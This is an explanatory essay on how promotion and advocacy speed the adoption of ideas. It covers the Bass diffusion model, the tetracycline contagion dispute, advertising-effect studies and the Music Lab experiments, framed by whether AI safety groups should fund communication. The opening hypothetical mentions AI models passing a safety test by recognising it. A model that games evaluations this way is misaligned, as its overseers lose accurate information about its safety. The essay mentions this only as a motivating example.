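# How promotion and advocacy affect the adoption of ideas, and whether AI safety researchers should advocate

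## What promotion and advocacy are, and why their effect is hard to measure

Promotion is any deliberate effort to get people to notice an idea or product or to make it more appealing, from a television advertisement to a scientist's post about a new paper. Advocacy is promotion that asks for a particular decision, such as a law, a company policy or a halt to a project. People promote and advocate because merit alone does not determine which ideas spread. For AI safety researchers, who work to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, whether to do so is partly a budget question, because money spent on salaries for persuasion can't be spent on research.

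Suppose a group of four researchers discovers that AI models can pass a common safety test just by recognising it. The finding is sound, and the group can afford to hire one more person. Should it hire another researcher, or someone to tell people about the finding?

Suppose a group has four researchers who each produce one finding a year, and AI developers use one finding in ten. Hiring a fifth researcher raises the number of findings used each year from 0.4 to 0.5. Hiring a communicator instead does equally well if it raises the rate of use from 10% to 12.5%. For a group of n researchers, a communicator matches an extra researcher by raising the rate by 1/n of its current value, so a group of twenty needs a rise only from 10% to 10.5%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation ignores that findings differ in importance, that one communicator cannot serve twenty researchers as well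 as four, and that promotion may damage the group's standing. Still, the choice depends largely on how much promotion raises the chance that somebody uses a finding.

### Adoption, diffusion and the four audiences

Adoption is the decision to use an idea, method, product or policy. A developer who praises the group's improved test but keeps running the old one has not adopted it. Everett Rogers, whose book *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962) supplied much of the vocabulary, defined adoption a little more strictly. The reference publisher EBSCO quotes his definition as "full use of an innovation as the best course of action available".

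Diffusion is the spread of an idea or product through a population over time. Miller, in *Rogers' Innovation Diffusion Theory (1962, 1995)*, lists Rogers's four elements of diffusion: an innovation, the channels that carry word of it, time, and the members of a social system. Diffusion can happen without promotion, as when one engineer mentions a method to another over lunch, but in practice the two mix. *A scoping review of frameworks in empirical studies* (Baumann, Hooley and colleagues, 2022) collects definitions from research on how health evidence spreads, and one describes a continuum from spontaneous, informal spread to planned, centralised persuasion. A press release may start a conversation that continues without further promotion, which makes it hard to tell how much of the eventual spread the press release caused.

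Public engagement means explaining research to people outside the field and responding to them. It is also advocacy when the researcher asks for a decision. An interview about the flawed test is public engagement, and it becomes advocacy too if the researcher adds that regulators should stop accepting the test. In *Advocacy*, a study of climate scientists, Messling, Lu and van Eck (2025) separate the two more sharply. They define advocacy as a plea meant to persuade, and engagement as only relaying information about research. They concede that the distinction can be hard to make in practice, because anyone who explains research has to choose what to stress. They also report the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt's view that all climate communication advocates something, if only a better public understanding.

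A scale works better here than a dividing line. Simon Donner, another climate scientist, proposed one that runs from objective judgements to normative ones. As Messling and colleagues summarise it, a statement moves towards the advocacy end as the speaker's worldview, the scientific uncertainty and the professional risk weigh more heavily in it. "Models can pass this test by recognising it" is near the scientific end. "No company should release a model on the basis of this test" is well towards the advocacy end, since it depends on how one weighs delay against harm.

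Some definitions are much wider. Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt count every form of research, along with journalism, coalition-building and lobbying, as advocacy if it is part of a concerted effort to direct policy towards useful ends, according to a summary of their essay by BetterEvaluation, a resource on evaluation methods. This definition suits a foundation reviewing its whole portfolio, but it doesn't help decide how to use the spare salary, because both candidates for the job could count as advocates.

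Adoption means different things for different audiences. Other researchers adopt a finding when they build on it, and citations are a rough measure of that. AI developers adopt it when they change how they train, test or release their models. Lawmakers and officials adopt it by writing it into a law or a rule. Members of the public can rarely adopt a safety measure themselves. They can vote, complain, sign petitions and choose products, but their opinions lead to adoption only if a legislature or a company responds. Applying evidence about one audience to another therefore requires an argument. For example, knowing that a post led ecologists to download a paper helps very little in predicting what would persuade a senator.

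### Five degrees of engagement

A research group has more options than silence and campaigning. Five are worth keeping apart:

1. *Publishing only.* The group releases its paper and code and presents them to specialists.
2. *Explaining findings to the public.* Staff write plain summaries, talk to journalists and answer officials' questions. They describe the flaw in the test and ask nobody to act on it.
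3. *Stating a personal view on policy.* A researcher argues, under their own name, that regulators should stop relying on the test, or signs an open letter to that effect. The employer takes no position.
4. *Campaigning as an organisation.* The group itself asks for the law or the company policy, and puts its staff, budget and name behind the request.
5. *Funding or staffing a separate campaign group.* The research group pays for advocacy, or lends people to it, and another organisation does the asking.

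The order roughly follows how far the organisation commits itself to a particular decision, but cost and exposure do not rise steadily with commitment. A personal statement costs almost nothing but may harm the employer's reputation somewhat, since newspapers tend to print a researcher's affiliation beside the name. Backing a separate group can be very expensive but keep the research group's name out of view, at least until somebody traces the funding.

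### The safety community

The safety community consists of the researchers, research organisations and funders who work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. Some of the researchers work inside AI companies and some at universities. Others work at non-profits such as Apollo Research, Redwood Research and METR, which evaluates leading models. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how closely these people are connected. Many of the donors have ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that looks for the causes where money does the most good, and the best known of them is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. (Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, a news outlet that covers AI.)

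For years, most of the AI safety community did little beyond publishing, and often published mainly for itself. Researchers put their work on preprint servers, which carry papers before peer review, or on LessWrong, an online forum. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside academia why they avoided the usual machine-learning venues. According to Krueger, quoted in Transformer, one common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

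When the community did seek influence, it went to company executives and the policymakers it could reach directly. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* gives two reasons. Dense blog posts and private meetings seemed to influence decision-makers more than mainstream media did, and members feared that publicity would set off a race to build the systems that worried them. That fear had some basis, since Transformer reports that *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller about the danger, helped motivate the founding of OpenAI.

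Part of the community has since turned to the public. The clearest case is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded around 2000 and which did much to start the field. By its own account, MIRI focused on building communities from about 2006 to 2012, then on mathematical theory about intelligent agents, and from 2017 to 2020 on more engineering-heavy research. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI announced that broad public communication and policy change were now its top priority. It had grown more pessimistic about solving the technical problem in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments could agree to stop the most advanced AI development for a long time.

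A member of MIRI's communications team explained that MIRI does some work in Washington, but that its status as a 501(c)(3), the tax category for American charities, limits how much it can do. Such limits are one practical reason to fund a separate campaign group. Other organisations have campaigned on AI since 2023, and the community still disagrees about whether technical researchers should join them.

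### Confounding, trials and natural experiments

The obvious way to test whether promotion works is to compare promoted ideas with unpromoted ones. This is easy to do for scientific papers, because social media posts and citations are both counted publicly. Eysenbach (2011), in *Can Tweets Predict Citations?*, made an early comparison using articles from a medical journal. He saw that if papers with more tweets also have more citations, the tweets may have led to the citations, or both may reflect qualities of the paper itself. Branch, Cȏté and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion*, call the second explanation "good papers are good", meaning that exciting, timely work attracts both posts and citations, whether or not the posts lead anyone to cite it.

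Statisticians call this confounding. A third factor, here the quality of the paper, influences both the promotion and the outcome. Suppose 50 strong papers would collect 20 citations each and 50 ordinary papers would collect 10 each, whether or not anyone shares them, and people prefer to share the strong ones.

| How papers come to be shared | Group | Strong papers | Ordinary papers | Average citations |
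|---|---|---|---|---|
| People choose | Shared | 40 | 10 | 18 |
| People choose | Not shared | 10 | 40 | 12 |
| A coin toss decides | Shared | 25 | 25 | 15 |
| A coin toss decides | Not shared | 25 | 25 | 15 |

When people choose which papers to share, the shared papers end up with 50% more citations than the rest, and all of that gap comes from quality. In an observational study, which compares promoted and unpromoted cases as they occur, researchers can try to correct for this by matching papers on journal, subject or the author's fame. But they can correct only for factors that have been recorded, and these don't include how interesting a paper is.

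Tossing a coin to decide which papers to promote makes the study a randomised trial. The two groups of papers are then about equal in quality and in every other trait, including those nobody thought to measure. Branch and colleagues ran a trial of this kind, in which eleven scientists with large Twitter followings each took one journal. Each month a coordinator randomly drew five new articles from each journal, and the scientist tweeted about the first but not the other four. The scientists did not tell their followers about the experiment.

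The most pressing limit on trials is their size. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than one time in twenty. By that standard, a trial would need about 2,500 findings in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 10% to 12.5% that would justify the communicator's salary. No research group has close to that many. Experimenters therefore tend to measure things that come in larger numbers, such as downloads and citations, which don't establish that a developer or a government has adopted a finding. A trial with no significant result may also have missed an effect big enough to matter.

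Readers' limited attention creates a subtler problem. If they open the promoted paper instead of the unpromoted paper it is compared with, the difference in readership overstates the gain, because part of it comes from readers the unpromoted paper lost. That loss may not matter to the group that did the promoting, but it should matter to a funder who supports both groups.

People also do not always follow their random assignment. If a university offers press coverage to randomly chosen authors, some will refuse it and others would have found a journalist anyway. Joshua Angrist and Guido Imbens, who shared the 2021 Nobel memorial prize in economics, showed that such a study can still measure the effect of coverage, but only among those whose behaviour the offer changed (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *Natural experiments help answer important questions*, 2021). The result may predict the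 effect well for reluctant authors but poorly for enthusiastic ones.

Researchers often can't assign exposure at random, so they look for a natural experiment. *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions* (Craig, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) defines this as an event or process outside the researcher's control that divides a population into groups with more and less exposure to something. A press release from the University of California, San Diego (UCSD, 1991) describes an example. The sociologist David Phillips wanted to know whether coverage in the *New York Times* brought medical papers more citations, or whether its journalists merely picked papers that other scientists would have cited anyway. From August to November 1978, a strike kept the newspaper from its readers, but it still printed a reduced edition for the record, so its journalists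 went on choosing medical papers to cover. If the journalists were merely picking papers that would have been cited anyway, the papers chosen during the strike should have had the usual advantage in citations, whereas if publicity caused that advantage, it should have disappeared.

The design is clever, but unlike random assignment, it assumes that journalists filling a reduced edition that nobody would buy chose papers much as they did in normal months. *Conceptualising natural and quasi experiments in public health* raises the same worry about the method in general. Because the researchers do not control who is exposed, they cannot be sure they have removed the confounding.

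Advocacy is harder to study than the promotion of papers, partly because there are thousands of papers to compare but only one United States Congress. Teles and Schmitt, writing in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, observe that advocacy's impact is often indirect, and several groups usually campaign for the same bill while others campaign against it. The choice of fights can also bias estimates in either direction. Campaigners will look more effective than they are if they pick winnable fights, and less effective if they spend heavily on fights they are about to lose. Experimenters can randomise which message a survey respondent reads or which legislator gets a phone call, but not which countries have a movement for AI regulation. The best-measured effects of advocacy therefore concern opinions and small actions, while the evidence on laws comes mostly from natural experiments and case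 histories.

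## How marketing changes the speed at which a new product spreads

Adoption is easier to count for products than for ideas or laws, because a farmer either plants a new seed or doesn't. One of the first careful counts was of hybrid corn, a vigorous seed that resisted drought and disease. *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities*, by Ryan and Gross, reports that the seed left the experimental stage about 1927 and that nearly every farmer in Iowa was using it little more than ten years later. That was quick for a seed that, according to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong (2016), could not reproduce itself and was therefore an expensive choice during the Depression.

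### From hearing about a product to using it

Bryce Ryan, a sociologist at Iowa State, wanted to know how farmers had come to switch to the new seed. Iowa State University's *Changing How We Understand Change* recounts that he had his assistant, Neal Gross, interview 300 of them in Scranton and Grand Junction. In 1943 they reported that farmers had first heard about the seed from salesmen, but that neighbours did most to persuade them to try it. A few farmers adopted early, most adopted in the middle years and some held out, so the total number of adopters followed an S-shaped curve over time.

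In 1962, Rogers generalized this pattern into five stages: awareness, interest, evaluation, trial and adoption. A farmer learns that the seed exists, looks for more information, considers whether it would pay on his own land, tries it on a small plot and finally plants it everywhere. (Later editions of the book call the stages knowledge, persuasion, decision, implementation and confirmation.) Mass media and advertising matter most in the early stages, because they can cheaply make many people aware that something exists. Personal contact matters more later, when people are deciding whether it is any good.

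The division of labour is plausible, but the corn evidence for it is weak. Farmers were recalling decisions often several years old, and they might well have preferred to credit a neighbour rather than a salesman. There was also a rival explanation from economics. Iowa farmers began planting hybrid corn before Alabama farmers did and went from 10% to 90% of their acreage faster, and the economist Zvi Griliches attributed such differences largely to how profitable the seed was in each place. According to Burke, Fournier and Prasad (2007), many economists thought Griliches had refuted the sociologists' theories, though later research has made social ties harder to dismiss.

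### The Bass model

Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, put outside influence and imitation into one equation. Let F(t) be the share of eventual adopters who have adopted by time t, and let f(t) be the rate at which that share is growing. Among people who have not yet adopted, the rate of adoption is f(t) divided by 1 − F(t). Bass supposed that this rate has a constant part and a part that grows with the number of earlier adopters:

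f(t) / (1 − F(t)) = p + qF(t)

Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn (2017) call p the coefficient of external influence and q the coefficient of internal influence. The coefficient p covers advertising, news coverage and anything else that reaches people regardless of how many others have adopted, while q covers imitation.

Since f(t) is the derivative of F(t), the equation can be rearranged as

dF / [(p + qF)(1 − F)] = dt

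Integrating both sides, with F = 0 at launch, gives

(p + qF) / [p(1 − F)] = e^((p+q)t)

and solving for F gives

F(t) = [1 − e^(−(p+q)t)] / [1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t)]

New adoptions per year, f = (p + qF)(1 − F), start low because there are few adopters to imitate and end low because few people are left to adopt. If q is larger than p, they peak when F reaches (q − p)/2q, slightly under half, which by the second equation happens at time ln(q/p)/(p + q). Otherwise, adoptions are highest at launch and then decline.

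In *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969), Bass fitted the equation to the sales histories of eleven long-lasting consumer goods and predicted the size and timing of peak sales well. *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, an online marketing text, reports average values of p between 0.0007 and 0.03 and of q between 0.38 and 0.53. If we take these coefficients at face value, imitation (q) seems to dominate.

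Suppose q is 0.4, and a publicity campaign doubles p from 0.01 to 0.02. The peak moves from 9.0 years after launch to 7.1.

| Years after launch | Adoption with p = 0.01 | Adoption with p = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3% | 6% |
| 5 | 14% | 25% |
| 10 | 59% | 76% |
| 15 | 92% | 96% |

The campaign nearly doubles adoption at year five but makes little difference by year fifteen. Outside influence directly accounts for about 9% of all eventual adoptions without the campaign and 15% with it. About three-fifths of the extra adoption at year five comes from imitation, as the additional early adopters attract others.

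An early campaign therefore raises adoption by year ten more than a late one. With no campaign, adoption at year ten is 59%. A campaign that runs only for the first two years, after which p falls back to 0.01, raises it to 70%, and a permanent campaign raises it to 76%. Running the two-year campaign from year eight to year ten instead raises it only to 60%, because by then the product has so many users that advertising adds little to what people learn from each other.

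The value of a lead of nearly two years depends on what happens in the meantime. Suppose that a group's improved safety test spreads among AI developers along these curves, and that in year five a regulator will require whichever test at least a fifth of them use. The campaign then decides whether the test is required, since 25% of developers would be using it with the campaign and 14% without. If there is no deadline, the campaign still brings nearly two years of earlier use, which may be valuable if dangerous models arrive in that time. A two-year lead could also let an inferior test keep a better one out for good, if developers copy the test they see most often and rarely switch once they have built their procedures around it.

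Bass also treated the final number of adopters as fixed. In his model, everyone in the target group eventually adopts, and promotion can only change when they do. That assumption is tolerable for forecasting sales of a product that is already selling, but poor for a new idea, which may never catch on. Some marketing researchers have proposed letting price and promotion change the size of the market too. The Bass calculation understates the value of promotion if promotion can save an idea that would otherwise have died out, and overstates it if nearly everyone who hears about the idea rejects it.

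### Adding advertising and price

The original equation contains no advertising budget and no price, and yet it fits sales curves well. Bass, Krishnan and Jain (1994), in *Why the Bass Model Fits without Decision Variables*, explained this by generalising it. They multiplied the right-hand side by a factor x(t), which depends on what the seller does:

f(t) / (1 − F(t)) = [p + qF(t)] × x(t)

x(t) = 1 + α × (proportional change in price) + β × (proportional increase in advertising)

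Here α is normally negative, so a price cut speeds adoption. If price and advertising stay constant, x is 1 and the equation is the same as the basic Bass model. If they change by a steady percentage each year, x is some other constant, and the result is an ordinary Bass curve with p and q both multiplied by x. For example, if β is 0.5, price stays constant and advertising grows by 20% a year, x is 1.1, adoption runs 10% faster, and the peak in the slower case above moves from 9.0 years to 8.2. So the good fit of the basic model is not evidence that advertising and price are unimportant, because a forecaster who leaves them out just gets different values of p and q.

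Oddly, x depends on changes in advertising but not on its level. If a company doubles its budget and keeps it there, the formula speeds up adoption only once, when the budget rises, and the effect of steady spending is included in p. The formula also assumes that advertising speeds up imitation and outside influence by the same proportion, whereas doubling p, as above, left imitation unchanged. Sales curves alone give little help in choosing between these two assumptions.

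*Modeling Diffusion of Many Innovations via Multilevel Diffusion Curves* traces when pop radio stations began to play 534 singles. Stations ordinarily imitate one another, which produces an S-curve. Payola, the practice of paying stations to play a record, can overwhelm this imitation, and the curve then rises fastest at the start and steadily flattens. The Bass equation gives exactly this shape when q is zero. The singles with a documented history of payola fitted the pattern, so promotion can replace ordinary diffusion when the promoter can pay for adoption directly. Most campaigns for an idea can't do that and have to rely on persuasion.

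Sales of a new product can follow an S-curve without any imitation. This happens if the price falls steadily and most people are willing to pay a middling amount, while a few would pay much more or much less. Van den Bulte and Lilien (2001), in *Medical Innovation Revisited*, quote the sociologist Max Weber on people in a street who all put up their umbrellas when a shower begins, because they are reacting to the rain rather than copying one another.

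### The tetracycline dispute

For decades the best-known evidence of imitation came from a study of doctors. Lederle, an American drug company, launched the antibiotic tetracycline in November 1953. James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel studied its spread in four small Illinois cities. Their interviewers asked 228 doctors whom they turned to for advice and with whom they discussed their work. The researchers also used prescription records to find out when 125 general practitioners first prescribed the drug. In *Medical Innovation* (1966), they attributed much of its spread to contact among doctors.

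The project had started as market research. Pfizer, another drug company, wanted to know whether to keep advertising in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, and the sociologists turned this question into a study of social networks. The published analysis contained little about marketing. Coleman later recalled that he never saw the communities in the study.

Van den Bulte and Lilien examined how the drug companies had marketed tetracycline. Lederle budgeted for 105 mailings to every doctor in the United States in the first year, about two a week. It placed 26 advertisements in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* and more in state, county and specialist journals, and its salesmen called on doctors everywhere. "We swamped them with Achromycin," one salesman said, using Lederle's brand name for the drug. So if two doctors who knew each other both began prescribing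 tetracycline in the spring of 1954, one may have influenced the other, or Lederle may have influenced both.

To separate these explanations, Van den Bulte and Lilien estimated the odds that a doctor who had not yet prescribed the drug would start in a given month. They accounted for the doctor's age, reading and attitude to science, and for how many relevant colleagues were already prescribing. They measured colleagues' influence in four ways. Two counted people the doctor talked to, and two counted doctors with similar positions in the network, whom he might copy for fear of losing status. They measured marketing by counting pages of advertising in three widely read medical magazines, and assumed that its accumulated effect faded by a quarter each month.

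Without the advertising data, colleagues appeared to matter in all four versions. The odds of adopting were two to three times as high for a doctor with the greatest possible exposure to adopters as for a doctor with none. Once Van den Bulte and Lilien added advertising, none of the four effects was statistically significant. The effect of Lederle's advertising was significant in every version, and they estimated that at its strongest it multiplied the odds of adoption by about three and a half. Advertising by the other companies had no detectable effect.

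This is good evidence against the original claim, but weaker evidence that marketing caused doctors to adopt the drug. The advertising figures vary by month but not by doctor, so anything else that built up over those months could have produced the same result. Lederle's advertising also rose almost in step with the number of doctors prescribing, which makes it hard for any statistical method to separate the effects of the two. And the model treats adoption as a single step. Van den Bulte and Lilien concede that if marketing made doctors aware of the drug and colleagues then helped persuade them, the stronger effect could have hidden the weaker one.

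The doctors' own recollections suggest that something like this happened. The table shows some of the sources that 87 of them mentioned when asked how they came to adopt tetracycline. The percentages in the middle column are shares of all the intermediate sources they named.

| Source | First source | Intermediate sources | Final source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company salesmen | 52% | 27% | 5% |
| Direct mail | 22% | 16% | 14% |
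| Journal articles | 6% | 21% | 21% |
| Colleagues | 10% | 15% | 28% |

In these figures, colleagues were the most common final source and salesmen almost never were, as Rogers's stages would predict. Van den Bulte and Lilien nonetheless cite the figures to argue that colleagues were a minor influence.

Other researchers had already cast doubt on the size of the effect. Burt (1987), in *Social Contagion and Innovation*, concluded that contagion, meaning the influence of earlier adopters on later ones, was not the dominant factor in tetracycline's spread. Peter Marsden and Joel Podolny found no significant contagion in 1990, and in 1993 David Strang and Nancy Tuma found that the answer depended on how they specified the model. However, a later reanalysis of Van den Bulte and Lilien's data, which gave each city and month its own baseline rate of adoption, found that a doctor's network did contribute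 significantly and that the apparent effect of marketing was misleading. Records of some 120 doctors over 17 months are probably not enough data to settle the question.

Newer studies have a great advantage because drug companies now record which doctors their salespeople visit. *Opinion Leadership and Social Contagion in New Product Diffusion* (Iyengar, Van den Bulte and Valente, 2011) combined such records with data on which doctors discussed cases with each other or referred patients. It found contagion even after controlling for sales calls and for changes that affected all doctors at once. Van den Bulte was the leading critic of the tetracycline evidence, which makes this result somewhat more credible. *The Role of Targeted Communication and Contagion in Product Adoption*, a study of doctors in Manhattan, also reports that both marketing and contagion mattered, with contagion adding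 about 11% to the effect of marketing.

That 11% is hard to reconcile with the Bass example, where imitation accounts for about nine adoptions in ten. The two figures don't measure exactly the same thing, but the gap suggests that a fitted q often includes the effects of falling prices, product improvements and other changes that coincide with growth in the number of users. If so, early promotion leads to fewer later adoptions than the Bass calculation implies, and it gives the product a shorter head start.

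Imitation probably also depends on how risky the product seems. Tetracycline closely resembled drugs that doctors already used, had fewer side effects and showed results quickly, so doctors had little reason to wait for a colleague's verdict. *What shifts threshold distributions in social contagions?* (Lazzaro, Mariani and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment in which 399 people played for real money. Participants could take a sure 100 points or "adopt" a product by drawing a ball from an urn, which paid 300 points if the ball was blue and nothing if it was orange. They said whether they would adopt if none, one, two, three or all four of their peers had. When they could see that 90% of the balls were blue, those willing to adopt needed an average of 0.3 adopting peers. When the researchers increased the uncertainty by hiding the colour of half the balls, the average rose to 1.6,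 and the share of people whose decision depended on their peers at all rose from 14% to 58%.

*Social Contagion in New Product Trial and Repeat* reports that doctors influenced each other both in first prescribing a risky drug and in continuing to prescribe it. Well-connected doctors who prescribed a lot influenced whether others tried the drug, but not whether those others kept prescribing it. A famous early user may therefore do more to get people to try a new method than to keep them using it.

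### How much advertising sells

Marketing researchers usually measure the effect of advertising as an elasticity, the percentage change in a brand's sales when its advertising rises by 1%. In *New and Enduring Empirical Generalizations on Advertising Elasticity* (2011), Raj Sethuraman, Gerard Tellis and Richard Briesch pooled 872 short-term estimates from 57 studies and found an average of 0.12, compared with 0.22 in an earlier review.

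Suppose a company sells $10 million of goods a year, keeps 40 cents of each dollar after production costs and spends $500,000 on advertising. Increasing its advertising by 10% costs $50,000. If the elasticity is 0.12, sales rise by 1.2%, or $120,000. The company keeps $48,000 of that after production costs, so it roughly breaks even. If the true elasticity is a fifth as large, it keeps less than $10,000 for the same $50,000 of advertising.

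Korkames, Stanley and Stremersch (2025) assembled 538 elasticities for consumer brands and corrected for flaws in the original models and for publication bias, which arises when studies that find large effects are more likely to be published. The corrected overall estimate, which is less than a fifth of the uncorrected one, may be closer to the truth.

Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021), in *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, avoided publication bias differently, by estimating the effect of television advertising for 288 brands with a common method and reporting all of the results. Their elasticities were much smaller than those in the earlier literature, and many were negative or statistically indistinguishable from zero. For more than 80% of the brands, the last dollar spent on television advertising lost money. Television advertising as a whole was profitable for only a third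 of them. More than a tenth of the brands therefore profited from advertising but would have made more money by doing less of it.

Older estimates also run high because of the same confounding problem that affects comparisons of shared and unshared papers. Companies advertise most when and where they expect to sell most, and online they target people who already look likely to buy. Analysts' attempts to correct for this often fail, even with very detailed data. In a set of large digital campaigns run as randomised trials, the ads raised outcomes close to a purchase by a median of 5%. Two sophisticated observational methods put the rise in the same outcomes at 24% and 64%.

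eBay provides the clearest case. The company paid search engines to show its advertisements, including to people who had typed "eBay" into the search box. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, tested this by switching advertisements off. When eBay stopped buying them for its own name on Microsoft's MSN, clicks from MSN fell by 5.6%, but part of a change like that may be seasonal. eBay had kept its advertisements on Google, so the researchers could use Google traffic for comparison. They concluded that advertising on the company's own name had no measurable short-term benefit. People who were looking for eBay clicked on the ordinary search result instead.

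Advertisements on other search terms led new and infrequent users to buy more. But most of the money went on showing advertisements to regular customers, who would have bought anyway, so the average return was negative.

Lewis and Rao (2015) explain in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* why companies often can't tell that they are wasting money on this scale. They examined 25 trials by large American retailers and brokerages, most of which reached millions of customers. For the median trial, the plausible range for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide, so a campaign that lost 50% could look much the same as one that made 50%. According to a World Bank blog post on their work, only ten of the trials were large enough to detect whether the advertising had any effect, and only three were large enough to distinguish a campaign that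 broke even from one that returned 50%.

The effect of an advertisement on sales is hard to measure because purchases vary widely from one customer to the next, while the advertisement costs so little per person that it needs only a tiny effect to pay for itself. Lewis and Rao report that the standard deviation of individual sales is commonly ten times the average. Suppose customers spend $10 on average during a campaign, with a standard deviation of $100, and the company keeps half of each extra dollar. An advertisement that costs 10 cents per person breaks even if it raises spending by 20 cents per person. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise that small, the company needs nearly four million customers in each group. To tell a 50% return from breaking even, it needs about sixteen million in each.

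The small estimates for television advertising are more informative than a single disappointing trial, because they cover many brands and Shapiro and colleagues checked that low statistical power did not explain them.

### Why unknown products may differ

Most of these estimates concern brands that people already know. Another television advertisement for a famous soft drink can remind viewers that it exists but can't inform many of them. An unknown product is different, because nobody can adopt it before hearing about it. The eBay trials support this distinction directly, since the same advertising worked on new users and did nothing for regular ones. Sethuraman and his colleagues also found larger elasticities for products early in their life than for mature ones, although they relied on the kind of studies whose estimates later corrections have shrunk.

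However, people are uncertain about new products, and uncertain people wait to see what others do. Advertising may then produce a large audience that has heard of the product but is not yet willing to use it. A safety test that could delay a model's release is riskier to adopt than an antibiotic much like the last one. Its inventors may get further by persuading two respected developers to try it and report back than by publicizing it to all the others.

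## How visible popularity changes which ideas succeed

In the Bass model, imitation affects how fast one product reaches everyone who will eventually use it. When several options compete, imitation may also affect which one people choose. Social influence is the effect that seeing other people's choices has on one's own. People constantly see those choices online, in counts of downloads, votes, signatures and citations. If the counts sway people strongly enough, a promoter could make a weak idea popular by giving it an early lead. Researchers can test this unusually well because they can create an early lead on a website and watch what happens to it.

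### How a small lead grows or fades

In a simple model, two equally good safety tests start with one user each, and each newcomer picks a test with probability equal to that test's current share of users. The first newcomer is equally likely to choose either. The chosen test then has two of the three users, so the second newcomer chooses it with probability 2/3. If that happens, the third chooses it with probability 3/4. All three therefore choose the same test half the time (2/3 × 3/4), compared with a quarter of the time if they ignored each other's choices.

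One test now has four of the five users, and on average its share stays at 80% however many more people join. Across all possible histories, every long-run split between the two tests is equally likely, so in half of them one test ends up with more than three-quarters of the users, although neither test is better. Sociologists use the term cumulative advantage for this process, in which past success makes further success more likely and small early differences turn into large, lasting ones.

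A lead can shrink if people give popularity less weight. If newcomers choose by popularity half the time and toss a coin otherwise, they choose the test with an 80% share only 65% of the time. In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, van de Rijt (2019) states that, in general, a lead lasts only if newcomers choose the leading option at least as often as their predecessors did. In his example, only 15% of people would choose an inferior option on their own, but 95% of the early choosers happen to pick it. If later people settle halfway between their own taste and the crowd's, 55% of them choose it. Once there are as many later choosers as early ones, its overall share has fallen to 75%, so only 45% of the next people choose it, and the decline continues.

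The decline is slow, though. By the same rule, if 100 people made the accidental early choices, the inferior option would keep its overall majority until about 420 more people had chosen. A temporary lead may therefore still determine which test a regulator requires.

### The Music Lab

The best-known evidence on how much weight people give to popularity comes from a music website that Salganik, Dodds and Watts built for *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 participants, most of whom came from a website popular with American teenagers. Participants could listen to songs, rate them and download them for free.

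The researchers ran the experiment twice. Each time, about 1,400 people saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned the others to eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, where participants could also see how often earlier members of their own world had downloaded each song. The worlds were in effect eight reruns of history with the same songs and the same kind of audience. The researchers measured a song's quality by its popularity among the people who chose independently.

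In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in each of the eight worlds than among the independent listeners. Success was also less predictable, in that a song's share of downloads differed more between two worlds than between two random halves of the independent group. Both effects were stronger in the second experiment, which listed songs by popularity, than in the first, which arranged them randomly. Salganik and colleagues wrote that the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

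The top songs varied most in their share of downloads, because a good song could be a modest success in one world and a huge hit in another. Middling songs varied most in rank. This suggests that early promotion can change an idea's rank most when the idea is neither excellent nor poor.

In the first experiment, the average song got only about 17 downloads in each world, and the typical participant listened to one song and downloaded none. Salganik and colleagues allowed for the noise from such small numbers by comparing the worlds with random halves of the independent group. They also suspected that social influence is far stronger in real markets, which have marketing, critics and media attention.

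### Whether quality recovers

In 2008 Salganik and Watts reported a harsher test. In two new worlds, they let downloads accumulate for a while and then reversed the chart. They swapped the download counts of the most and least popular songs, then the second most and second least popular, and so on through 24 pairs. In 20 of the pairs, the swap put the worse song ahead.

At first, the false chart got the worse songs more downloads than they would have had on quality alone. But van de Rijt reanalysed the data and found that the worse song's lead then shrank in all 20 pairs. Even the original favourite recovered, though people now had to scroll down to find it. Among the second half of the participants who saw the false chart, the favourite beat the song that had replaced it at the top by 75 downloads to 74 in one world and by 99 to 58 in the other. The experiment ended while the recovery was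 still going on.

Van de Rijt also reanalyzed the 2006 worlds. He split the downloads in each world into an earlier and a later half, and measured how closely the song ranking in each half matched the songs' quality. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match. The table gives the average correlations over the eight worlds and, as a benchmark, the correlation for a sample of independent listeners of the same size.

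| Order of songs on the page | Earlier half | Later half | Benchmark for later half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| By popularity | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

His conclusion that the correction was close to complete is right for the random order, but when songs appeared in order of popularity, as they do on many real websites, only about half of the gap had closed. Popularity may also still exaggerate differences in quality after it has stopped ranking worse songs above better ones. For example, the best song can come first in every world but have a far larger lead in some than in others.

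Van de Rijt tested whether people's choices eventually overturn a false lead in popularity. He put seven choices to 5,068 people online, including ones between pieces of music, wallpapers, environmental measures and film stars running for president. In each case he gave a false lead of about 93% to the option that only 31% to 41% of people chose on their own. The first hundred participants split about evenly, but by the end the better-liked option had a majority in all seven cases.

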